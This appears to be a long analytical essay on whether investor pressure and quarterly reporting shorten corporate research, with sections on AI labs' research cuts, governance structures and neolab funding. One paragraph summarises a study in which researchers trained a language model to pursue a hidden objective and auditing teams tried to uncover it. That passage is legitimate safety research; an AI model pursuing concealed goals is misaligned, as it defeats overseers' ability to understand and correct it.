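*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) avoids this problem by studying companies that had all applied to list, some of which later withdrew. If two similar companies apply in the same year and the Nasdaq drops soon after the second one applies, the second is more likely to withdraw, for reasons unrelated to its research. Movements in the index during the two months after each application therefore influence who lists in a roughly random way. The same movements at other times had no effect on companies' later inventions, which supports the method.

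The companies that listed produced as many patents as before, but these received about 40% fewer citations from later patents. Citations are a rough measure of how original and useful a patent is, so the companies seem to have moved towards safer research. The study covered nearly 2,000 companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013). Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by almost half. *Going Public* (2015) likewise predicts that newly listed companies will bring out more innovations but fewer breakthroughs.

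Quarterly pressure is only one possible cause. Inventors whose shares have made them rich may leave to start their own companies, and a company with new money may sensibly concentrate on selling what it has already invented. Newly listed companies also bought more technology from others. Patents acquired in takeovers made up almost a third of their total in the five years after listing, and were better than the ones they produced themselves. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) concludes that listings could still help innovation overall, because people may start more research companies if they can hope to list them one day.

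Patent quality fell much more at companies where the chief executive wasn't also chairman of the board and so had less protection from investors, which is evidence of pressure from shareholders.

Studies of research spending seem to contradict this. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), by Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues, used American corporate tax returns, which cover private companies far better than most other data. It found that listed companies invested more than similar private ones, particularly in R&D. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after listing, and a smaller share if they later went private. This makes sense because research is poor collateral for a loan, and shareholders don't require collateral.

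An earlier study, *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015) by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, found instead that listed companies invested less than private ones and responded more slowly to new opportunities. It used a commercial database of private companies' accounts and had no good measure of research, so the tax returns are better evidence about research.

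Bernstein's results and the tax data can both be right, because a company can spend more on research while choosing less ambitious projects. The stock market may therefore both increase the amount of research and shorten its horizon.

### Slow cancer trials

Cancer research lets us compare projects by how long they take. A trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much less time when the patients are very ill. One trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for about 13 months, while a trial for early prostate cancer followed patients for about nine years.

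*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that private companies invest too little in cancer prevention and in treatments for early cancer, where trials take longest. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded research and largely disappeared for blood cancers, where regulators accept an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a normal blood count. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing treatments.

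But impatient shareholders may be only partly responsible. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and it lasts 20 years however long the trials take. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year until the patent expires, and the company requires a 10% return. After a three-year trial, the drug has 17 years of protected sales, worth about $603 million when the trial starts. After a 12-year trial, it has eight years, worth about $170 million. If the slower drug also had 17 years of protected sales, it would be worth about $256 million.

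In this example, even a completely patient company would prefer the faster drug, and patent law adds to the faster drug's advantage. Budish and colleagues name both short-termism and the fixed patent term as possible causes. Their results are strong evidence that private funding favours quick projects, but much weaker evidence that quarterly reporting is the cause.

### Is the whole economy too short-sighted?

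If short-termism were severe, it should eventually cause visible economic damage. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked for that damage in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). Critics had accused American companies of short-termism since about 1980, so any that had neglected their future then should have been in trouble long before 2018. Instead, American corporate profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Kaplan also argued that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have made exceptional returns by funding them. Their average returns since the late 1990s had not been exceptional.

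Roe (2018), a law professor at Harvard, found in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* that economy-wide totals didn't fit the popular claim that companies buy back so many of their own shares that they "starve themselves of cash" for research. American R&D had been rising as a share of the economy. Capital spending had weakened, but it had also weakened in rich countries where the stock market has much less influence over companies. And companies had paid for many of the buybacks with cheap borrowing, so they still had cash to invest.

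Both arguments are strong reasons to doubt that quarterly reports are ruining American business, but weaker reasons to doubt that they do some smaller harm. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be too small to see in the national figures, and in Terry's model, profit targets raise the value of companies while slowing growth. We can't tell from high profits whether society is missing useful research, because most of the benefits of that research would have gone to people outside the companies.

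Total R&D spending is also a poor measure of how distant the payoff is, because it counts a small product update in the same way as a search for a new material. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018) that large American companies had been publishing less scientific research since 1980, even though they still valued patents. Short-termism is only one possible explanation. Companies may also have found it cheaper to rely on universities and start-ups, or harder to stop rivals from using what they published.

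### Would half-yearly reports help?

If quarterly reports shorten research, an obvious remedy is to publish fewer of them. On 5 May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the proposal came after President Trump advocated the idea, and the SEC hopes lighter reporting will encourage companies to go or stay public. Fenwick, another law firm, says the proposal mainly aims to lower costs and give companies more flexibility.

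Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explains that companies could choose whether to switch to semiannual reporting, and those that did could still publish first- and third-quarter results in earnings releases. The public had until 6 July to comment. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, counts more than 200,000 comments and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99% opposed. Letters from a campaign don't represent the public, but professional bodies objected too. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, was among those warning of wider information gaps and higher costs for investors.

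In late November 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that four accounting professors thought the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The SEC had not yet adopted the rule.

The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) used these changes to test whether frequent reporting reduces investment. It compared companies that had to start reporting more often with companies that already reported as often as the new rules required. According to the Cato Institute's summary (2020), investment at the companies that had to report more often fell by about 1.7% of total assets, or 22% of what they had been investing. Their efficiency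 and sales growth later declined as well, according to CPA Practice Advisor, which makes it less likely that they had only cut waste.

This is the best evidence for the SEC's proposal, but it is only indirect evidence about research. The study measured capital spending, which managers should be slower to cut than research, judging by both Stein's model and the accounting rules. It also covers companies from half a century ago, when investors had few other sources of information between reports.

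Britain's experience is more recent and points the other way. It began requiring listed companies to publish quarterly updates in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no significant effect on capital spending or research when the requirement began. Fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. These companies didn't invest noticeably more than the rest, and they lost some analyst coverage. The British requirement was mild, though, because the updates could be short descriptions without full accounts.

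*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes a laboratory experiment with results between the two. Participants playing managers became modestly more short-sighted when they had to report more often. But when they reported less often, they invested too much, and extra reports didn't correct that.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the SEC's rule would change research very little. Most large companies would probably keep publishing quarterly results, as British companies did, and analysts would keep forecasting them. Terry found bunching around forecasts of yearly profit, and those forecasts would remain even if every company switched to half-yearly reports. Investors could also reasonably give each half-yearly report more weight than a quarterly one, because six months of profit contains less noise.

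Investors would lose some information under semiannual reporting. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardised. Disclosures could also come later, which matters in the AI boom. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, and under semiannual reporting it could have waited until early 2027 to publish that.

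### What carries over to AI companies?

Most of this research is about companies that investors judge by current profit. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have instead paid for profits that are mostly more than ten years away. In Stein's terms, α is small, since this year's loss does little to predict profit in 2036. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so its investors may soon give current earnings more weight.

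Investors already watch AI labs' revenue. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe companies dividing their effort between growth and profit margins, while investors can change how much weight they give to each. AI labs are now in the growth phase. A lab can't raise this quarter's revenue by firing researchers, but it can move them, and the chips they use, from long-term research to products. Pressure for growth can therefore make research shorter-term without reducing its budget.

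A lab short of chips can have a very large financial incentive to put off a research project that needs five years. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annual revenue, so if investors kept that ratio, an extra $100 million of annual revenue would add $2.2 billion to its value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on answering customers' requests. At that rate, moving about $15 million a year of computing power from research to customers could produce the extra $100 million, if customers were waiting for capacity and would pay the usual prices. The gain would probably be smaller, since the customers still waiting may be less willing to pay.

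Labs are also unusually dependent on new money. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend far more cash than it generates over the rest of the decade, so it has to keep impressing investors and lenders. That makes π large in Stein's model, even if α is small. When investors expect 20% of a surprise to last, raising π from 2% to 10% increases the return a hidden project needs from 16% to 48%.

The hyperscalers, by contrast, are mature companies, and investors can learn a lot from their current profits, so α is larger. But for years they had enough spare cash to ignore the market, and Stein thought such reserves could protect long-term projects. Most of them have now spent that cash on data centres, so research inside Alphabet or Amazon may be more exposed to investors' moods than it was in 2023.

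Founders' voting control also protects some of these companies from shareholder pressure. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half at Alphabet, though they own far smaller shares of the companies. Other shareholders can't remove them or force a takeover. Bernstein's results suggest that such independence protects ambitious research. It also protects bad projects, which is the problem that profit targets solve in Terry's model. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so their managers are more exposed to shareholder pressure.

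Even a founder with most of the votes can't completely ignore the share price. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, so a long fall in the price makes it easier for rivals to hire them away. A founder may then have to choose between continuing a project that investors dislike and keeping the researchers needed to finish it.

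## How has investor pressure changed research at AI companies?

Since 2022, several AI companies have closed research groups, kept results secret or moved researchers to product work. Investor pressure is only one possible reason. A rival may have overtaken the company, or its leaders may believe that bigger models and products are the best way to make progress.

The details of a decision to cut research sometimes help to show whether the cause was investor pressure, competition or a change of mind about the science. A company that needs higher profits to please investors can be expected to cut its total costs, whereas one that fears a rival will usually spend the savings from the research cut on catching up. A company that has changed its mind about the science may drop a line of research even when profits are good and no rival is close.

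### Meta cut research twice

In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published an open letter asking the company to cut staff costs by at least 20% and capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. Three days later, Meta's shares fell almost 25% after the company reported weak results and plans for higher spending. Mark Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs within two weeks and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. Meta also lowered its planned capital spending for 2023 from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion. Zuckerberg said the cuts would make Meta a better technology company and improve its financial performance so it could carry out its long-term plans.

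Meta's job cuts reached Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the group it had set up in 2013 to do open, long-term research. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Meta had disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who had used AI to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins. Investors' demands are a good explanation for the job cuts overall, but they don't fully explain why Meta cut these jobs in particular, because it was also moving people into a new product group for generative AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

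In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. It spared TBD Lab, a new group building its next large models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

Investor pressure is a poor explanation for Meta's cuts. The company had been offering star researchers enormous pay packages, and a week after the cuts it said its capital spending would grow faster in 2026. Its shares then fell 11% in a day. Meta would hardly have announced faster spending growth if it had been trying to satisfy investors who wanted lower spending. Competition is a better explanation, since Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April and the company was trying to catch up.

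Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. In a Financial Times interview in January 2026, he said that Meta had chosen projects that were "essentially safe and proved". This is LeCun's side of the argument, but the scientific disagreement was real and much older than the cuts.

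### Google DeepMind holds papers back

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff the company would share papers only after turning the work into products.

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing interviews with seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month delay and needed approval from several people. Researchers also said managers had become reluctant to release work that rivals could use or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish under the new policies.

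A six-month delay in publishing research saves no money, so it does little for quarterly profit. It makes sense mainly as a way to stop rivals from copying the work. Reluctance to publish findings that make Gemini look bad is harder to interpret, because bad publicity can affect both customers and investors. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement.

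### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" over four years on superintelligence alignment, which is research into controlling AI much more capable than people. In May 2024, the alignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

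The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The promised amount could be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

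OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted that the company had more to do on safety. OpenAI had no quarterly forecasts to meet, but it needed to keep raising money. Popular products helped it do that and also kept it ahead of rivals, so Leike's complaint doesn't show whether fundraising or competition mattered more.

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. According to press reports of his memo, OpenAI would delay several other projects, including advertising. This looks more like a response to Google than to investors, because advertising was one of the quickest ways to bring in more revenue.

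In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior staff had left because OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. Researchers had to apply to executives for computing power, and some who worked on things other than language models got too little or none. Jerry Tworek, a research vice-president, had left in January to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the report's account and said that long-term foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

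Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can use most of its computing power for research while refusing nearly every project that doesn't involve its main kind of model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, compared with about $2 billion for running models for users, but the $5 billion includes work on the next version of ChatGPT.

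### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued.

The company attributed the change to competition. But less than two weeks earlier, it had announced $30 billion of new investment at a valuation of $380 billion, and few investors would pay that price for a lab that might stop making better models. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change, but they may not have needed to, since a lab that falls behind its rivals also has to raise money on worse terms.

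### Investors punished some spending and rewarded other spending

Technology shares fell sharply in July 2026. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq was 10% below its June peak on 29 July. Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley said the market was "no longer rewarding AI investment on faith alone".

| Company and results | Spending news | Results | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
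| Amazon, July | Raised its 2026 plan by $20 billion | Strong | Rose |
| Microsoft, July | Said its data centres would last longer | Strong | Rose |
| SpaceX, August | Spent more than $18 billion in the quarter, well above forecasts | Better than forecast | Fell |
| Microsoft, October | Lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion | Better than forecast | Rose about 4% |
| Alphabet, October | More than doubled its quarterly capex | Worse than forecast | Fell almost 13% |
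| Amazon, October | Kept its 2026 plan at $220 billion | Worse than forecast | Fell about 7% |

The October share price moves for Microsoft and Amazon are from after-hours trading. Amazon's shares rose when it increased its spending plan and fell when it left the plan unchanged, so the size of the plan can't have been investors' main concern. In October, Amazon and Alphabet both missed forecasts for revenue and profit, and Chittum reports that Alphabet had the worst trading day in its history. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports a "big cash flow beat" at Microsoft.

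SpaceX is the best example of investors punishing spending itself, because its shares fell even though its results beat forecasts. Most of its spending went on computing for an AI unit with steep losses. But the shares had already been falling steeply, so the spending may explain only part of the drop.

None of the companies in the table is known to have cut its spending plans because its shares fell. Amazon raised its plan within days of the Nasdaq's July low and kept to it in October. Microsoft blamed its small reduction on late deliveries and announced it before its shares moved. Alphabet and Amazon announced higher spending for 2027 with their October results, before investors could react. Their detailed plans for 2027 will therefore be a better test of whether the falls affected spending.

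In July, Microsoft said it would assume that data centres last 25 years instead of 15, which raises its reported profits. For a building that cost $15 billion, the change lowers depreciation from $1 billion a year to $600 million. The longer life may well be justified, since land, buildings and power equipment can serve several generations of chips.

Investors accepted very high spending if sales and cash flow were also good. A data centre can produce sales soon after it opens, but a ten-year research project can't, so investors who apply the same standard to research will favour work that improves the next product.

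### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, told investors that profit would not be the company's only aim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that people benefit from it over the long run.

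*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the founders' letter to investors. In it, they promise to keep the company's Claude models free of advertising and say Anthropic may move more slowly to make its systems safer, even if it loses ground to competitors. As an example, they cite a model that Anthropic at first kept from wide release because it was too good at cyberattacks. They also plan to put less effort into protecting current products and more into inventing new ones.

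Mowshowitz was less impressed by the rest of the filing, which mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly. On this reading, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped create it.

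Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares, but the company sold them above its planned price range. The buyers may have supported its aims or expected those aims to cost them very little.

### Who could stop a research cut?

If some Anthropic shareholders wanted to close a team working on a problem that may take ten years, they would almost certainly fail. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and selling more ordinary shares doesn't dilute it. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have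 no vote on general matters.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes Anthropic's special share as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares it with Zuckerberg's and Musk's control of their own companies. Shareholders who sued to make Anthropic put profit first would probably fail too, because the directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to do so.

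The protection is much weaker if Anthropic's founders want to close the team themselves. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation meet their duty to balance interests if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The team's researchers couldn't sue as employees, and neither could members of the public who might have benefited from the work.

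The trust, which Anthropic calls "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", could replace directors who approved the closure, but it can't order the company to keep the team. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. One of their four board seats also needs extra approval, and Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees are paid partly in shares, so they may be reluctant to support a decision that would lower the share price.

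Existing trustees choose new ones, so much depends on who they are. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Outsiders also can't easily check the trust's terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that the trust agreement was not public.

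The founders could also lose control. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. Vonk notes that their extra voting power passes to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the special share. The trust would still choose most of the board, so the trust may become more important then.

OpenAI relies instead on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards. These powers are stronger than the Anthropic trust's, but the committee's power covers safety procedures and releases, so it couldn't help a long-term research team that needed more chips. Many of the foundation's directors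 also sit on the company's board, although the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

Events at OpenAI have already shown that a legal power may have little effect in practice. The company's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, as it had the right to do. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the decision were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Even so, investors had helped to reverse the decision although they lacked the votes to do it themselves.

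In every case described here, managers decided to cut or restrict research, and shareholders never voted on it. Investors had influence because the companies wanted a higher share price or new money, and controlling the votes can't remove either need.

For now, cash probably protects Anthropic from investor pressure better than its voting rules do. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, while $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. That money alone could cover commitments at that rate for about 20 months. After that, Anthropic will need either much higher revenue or more funding from investors. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over its financing and rent, though there is no evidence that they have used these rights to influence its research.

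### Which research is most exposed?

Open publication looks especially vulnerable to investor pressure, because a company can restrict it without losing researchers or saleable products, while publishing immediately helps its rivals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring, because the researchers changed some of their criteria. The index covers disclosures about data, computing power and use, which outsiders need to check a company's claims.

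Exploratory work is at risk when it doesn't use the same methods as the company's main models. This was true of Meta's protein research, LeCun's work on physical-world models and the OpenAI projects that reportedly ran short of chips. A failed language-model project may still produce data or software that the next product can use, while a failed project on a different method may leave the company with almost nothing it can sell.

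Safety research varies widely in how useful it is for products. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or no papers in three areas where they also expected companies to have little incentive to do more: the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it.

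Anthropic has since done more of the third kind than that forecast suggested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. This work had no obvious use in a product at the time, although companies that rely on AI agents may eventually pay for good ways to detect hidden goals.

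Company safety research has also grown. Google DeepMind's main team for long-term AI safety reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in size in less than two years. Meanwhile, the company was making it harder to publish some of its other work.

A safety team can grow quickly and still become a smaller part of its lab. Suppose it has 5% of the lab's researchers and grows by 38% in a year while the rest of the lab doubles. Its share drops to about 3.5%. The larger team can solve more problems, but it may fall further behind if the number of problems grows with the lab.

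Research that one company neglects can continue elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI to work on much the same problems. Counting only what OpenAI lost would therefore exaggerate the damage to the field, as long as other companies or investors keep funding the work.

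## Will investors pay for research with no product in sight?

Several researchers who left the large AI companies have raised money to do the work they couldn't do there. Investors call their companies "neolabs", meaning start-ups that do research first and develop products later. Leonis Capital, a venture firm, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024. Most of these labs have no revenue. Radical Ventures, which owns shares in several neolabs, uses a narrower definition and counts more than $40 billion in over 40 labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT came out.

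These sums are the best argument that a boom lengthens research horizons. A start-up has to show sales soon when money is scarce, but when it is plentiful, investors will pay for ideas that may take years to test, and researchers have an alternative to employers who want a better product next quarter. But a lab with no product can still have very little time if it spends its money fast.

### Where the labs stand

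Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company says it will build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It had released no model, product or paper by mid-November 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

Investors have kept paying anyway. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply chips that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA didn't give the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion.

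The table compares SSI with five other labs. Most of the figures come from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

| Lab | Money raised | Reported valuation | Products by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | $32 billion, in April 2025 | None |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | $25 billion before new money | Beam 1.0, an open-weight model |
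| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion | $12 billion, before it had a product | Inkling, a language model, and Tinker, a tool for adapting models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | None |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before new money | None |
| World Labs | About $1 billion | $8.2 billion, the price AMD agreed to pay | Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes |

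SSI has about 50 employees. If each cost $2 million a year, its $8 billion would pay them for 80 years, but chips could use up the money much sooner. FutureSearch expects SSI to have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, which would cost $14.5 billion to build at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. SSI can rent instead, but it will probably still need more investment or some revenue. Sutskever has already become less strict about releases. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports an interview in which he said that even going straight for superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

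Reflection has less time. It rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, so even if it still had all $4.6 billion, the money would cover about two and a half years of rent.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs works on world models, which learn how physical surroundings change and how objects respond to actions. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among its backers. Fortune (2025) reported that the size of the valuation LeCun was seeking before the company had any revenue had already added to worries about a bubble. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans.

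World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build world models, shows how investors can make money without waiting for the research to finish. In September 2026, the chip designer AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that Li will become AMD's chief scientist. Founders and staff own part of the company, so its investors will get less than eight times their money, but even the earliest will have waited less than three years. World Labs (2026) says its team will stay together as a research organisation inside AMD. The team's budget will then depend on a listed company that reports profits every quarter.

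### Ten years to get the money back

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years, sometimes with an extension of a year or two. It invests money from pension funds, university endowments and other investors. Its managers typically choose companies in the first three to five years, then have to sell their stakes and return the money before the fund ends. A 15-year research project that the fund backs in its third year would finish in year 18.

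Most of the companies in a fund return little or nothing, so the fund depends on a few that do extremely well. Suppose it puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, and each has a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money and a 95% chance of returning nothing. The fund spends $100 million and gets back $500 million on average. If the start-ups succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail, but the average return is high enough to attract investors who also own many other things.

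A fivefold return is worth less the later it arrives. The last column of the table shows what the expected payoff on each dollar invested is worth today if investors require a 20% annual return.

| Years until the payoff | Yearly return | Value today per dollar invested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 38% | $2.01 |
| 8 | 22% | $1.16 |
| 10 | 17% | $0.81 |
| 15 | 11% | $0.32 |

The investment stops being worthwhile if the return takes more than about nine years. For a 15-year project to break even, the chance of a 100-fold return would have to be about 15% instead of 5%. Giving the fund more time removes the deadline, but later returns are still discounted. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate investor that Bill Gates founded, set its first fund's life at 20 years, but a 20-year fund that required 20% a year would still reject the project. An investor who required only 8% a year would value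 each dollar invested in it at $1.58.

High valuations also reduce the appeal. A fund that bought SSI shares at a $32 billion valuation would need the company to reach $3.2 trillion for a 100-fold return, and more if SSI sold new shares in the meantime. This is possible, since Nvidia's value has peaked at $5.7 trillion, but very few companies have ever been worth that much.

A fund can also sell its stake before the research is finished, if the next buyer can see that the work is going well. Biotechnology has long relied on this. A drug company raises money in stages, and each clinical trial gives new investors a result to judge. Leonis points out that neolabs have no such agreed milestones. Investors look instead at who founded the lab, who has joined it and how eager other investors are, so a popular funding round can become a reason to pay more in the next one. Nvidia did see some of SSI's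 closely guarded research before investing, but outsiders can't check what it saw.

Much of the enthusiasm for neolabs may also come from investors expecting quick results. Leonis explains that venture funds turned away from physical technologies in the 2010s because software companies could spend a few million dollars and find out within months whether customers wanted their product. AI research appeals to them again because a model breakthrough can reach paying customers in months. Investors may therefore have become more willing to take scientific risks without becoming much more patient.

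FutureSearch forecasts when each lab will first have a model among the world's best. Its median dates are April 2031 for SSI and June 2039 for AMI. Both ranges are very wide, and its usual measure, a ranking of language models, suits AMI badly. FutureSearch concludes that people who fund neolabs are betting that OpenAI and Anthropic won't build superintelligence first. That is too strong a claim about all investors, because World Labs' backers will profit without the company ever winning that race.

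Chipmakers have other reasons to be patient. Radical finds that Nvidia invests in these labs more actively than any venture firm, and that labs usually spend well over half their money on computing power. When a lab spends Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips, the stake costs Nvidia only what those chips cost to make. Nvidia can therefore afford to wait much longer than a venture fund, at least while other customers keep its profits high.

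### When the next investor doesn't appear

In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf tested how plentiful funding affects start-ups. They studied American companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in hot markets, when venture funds were making many investments, were more likely to fail. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and more citations per patent.

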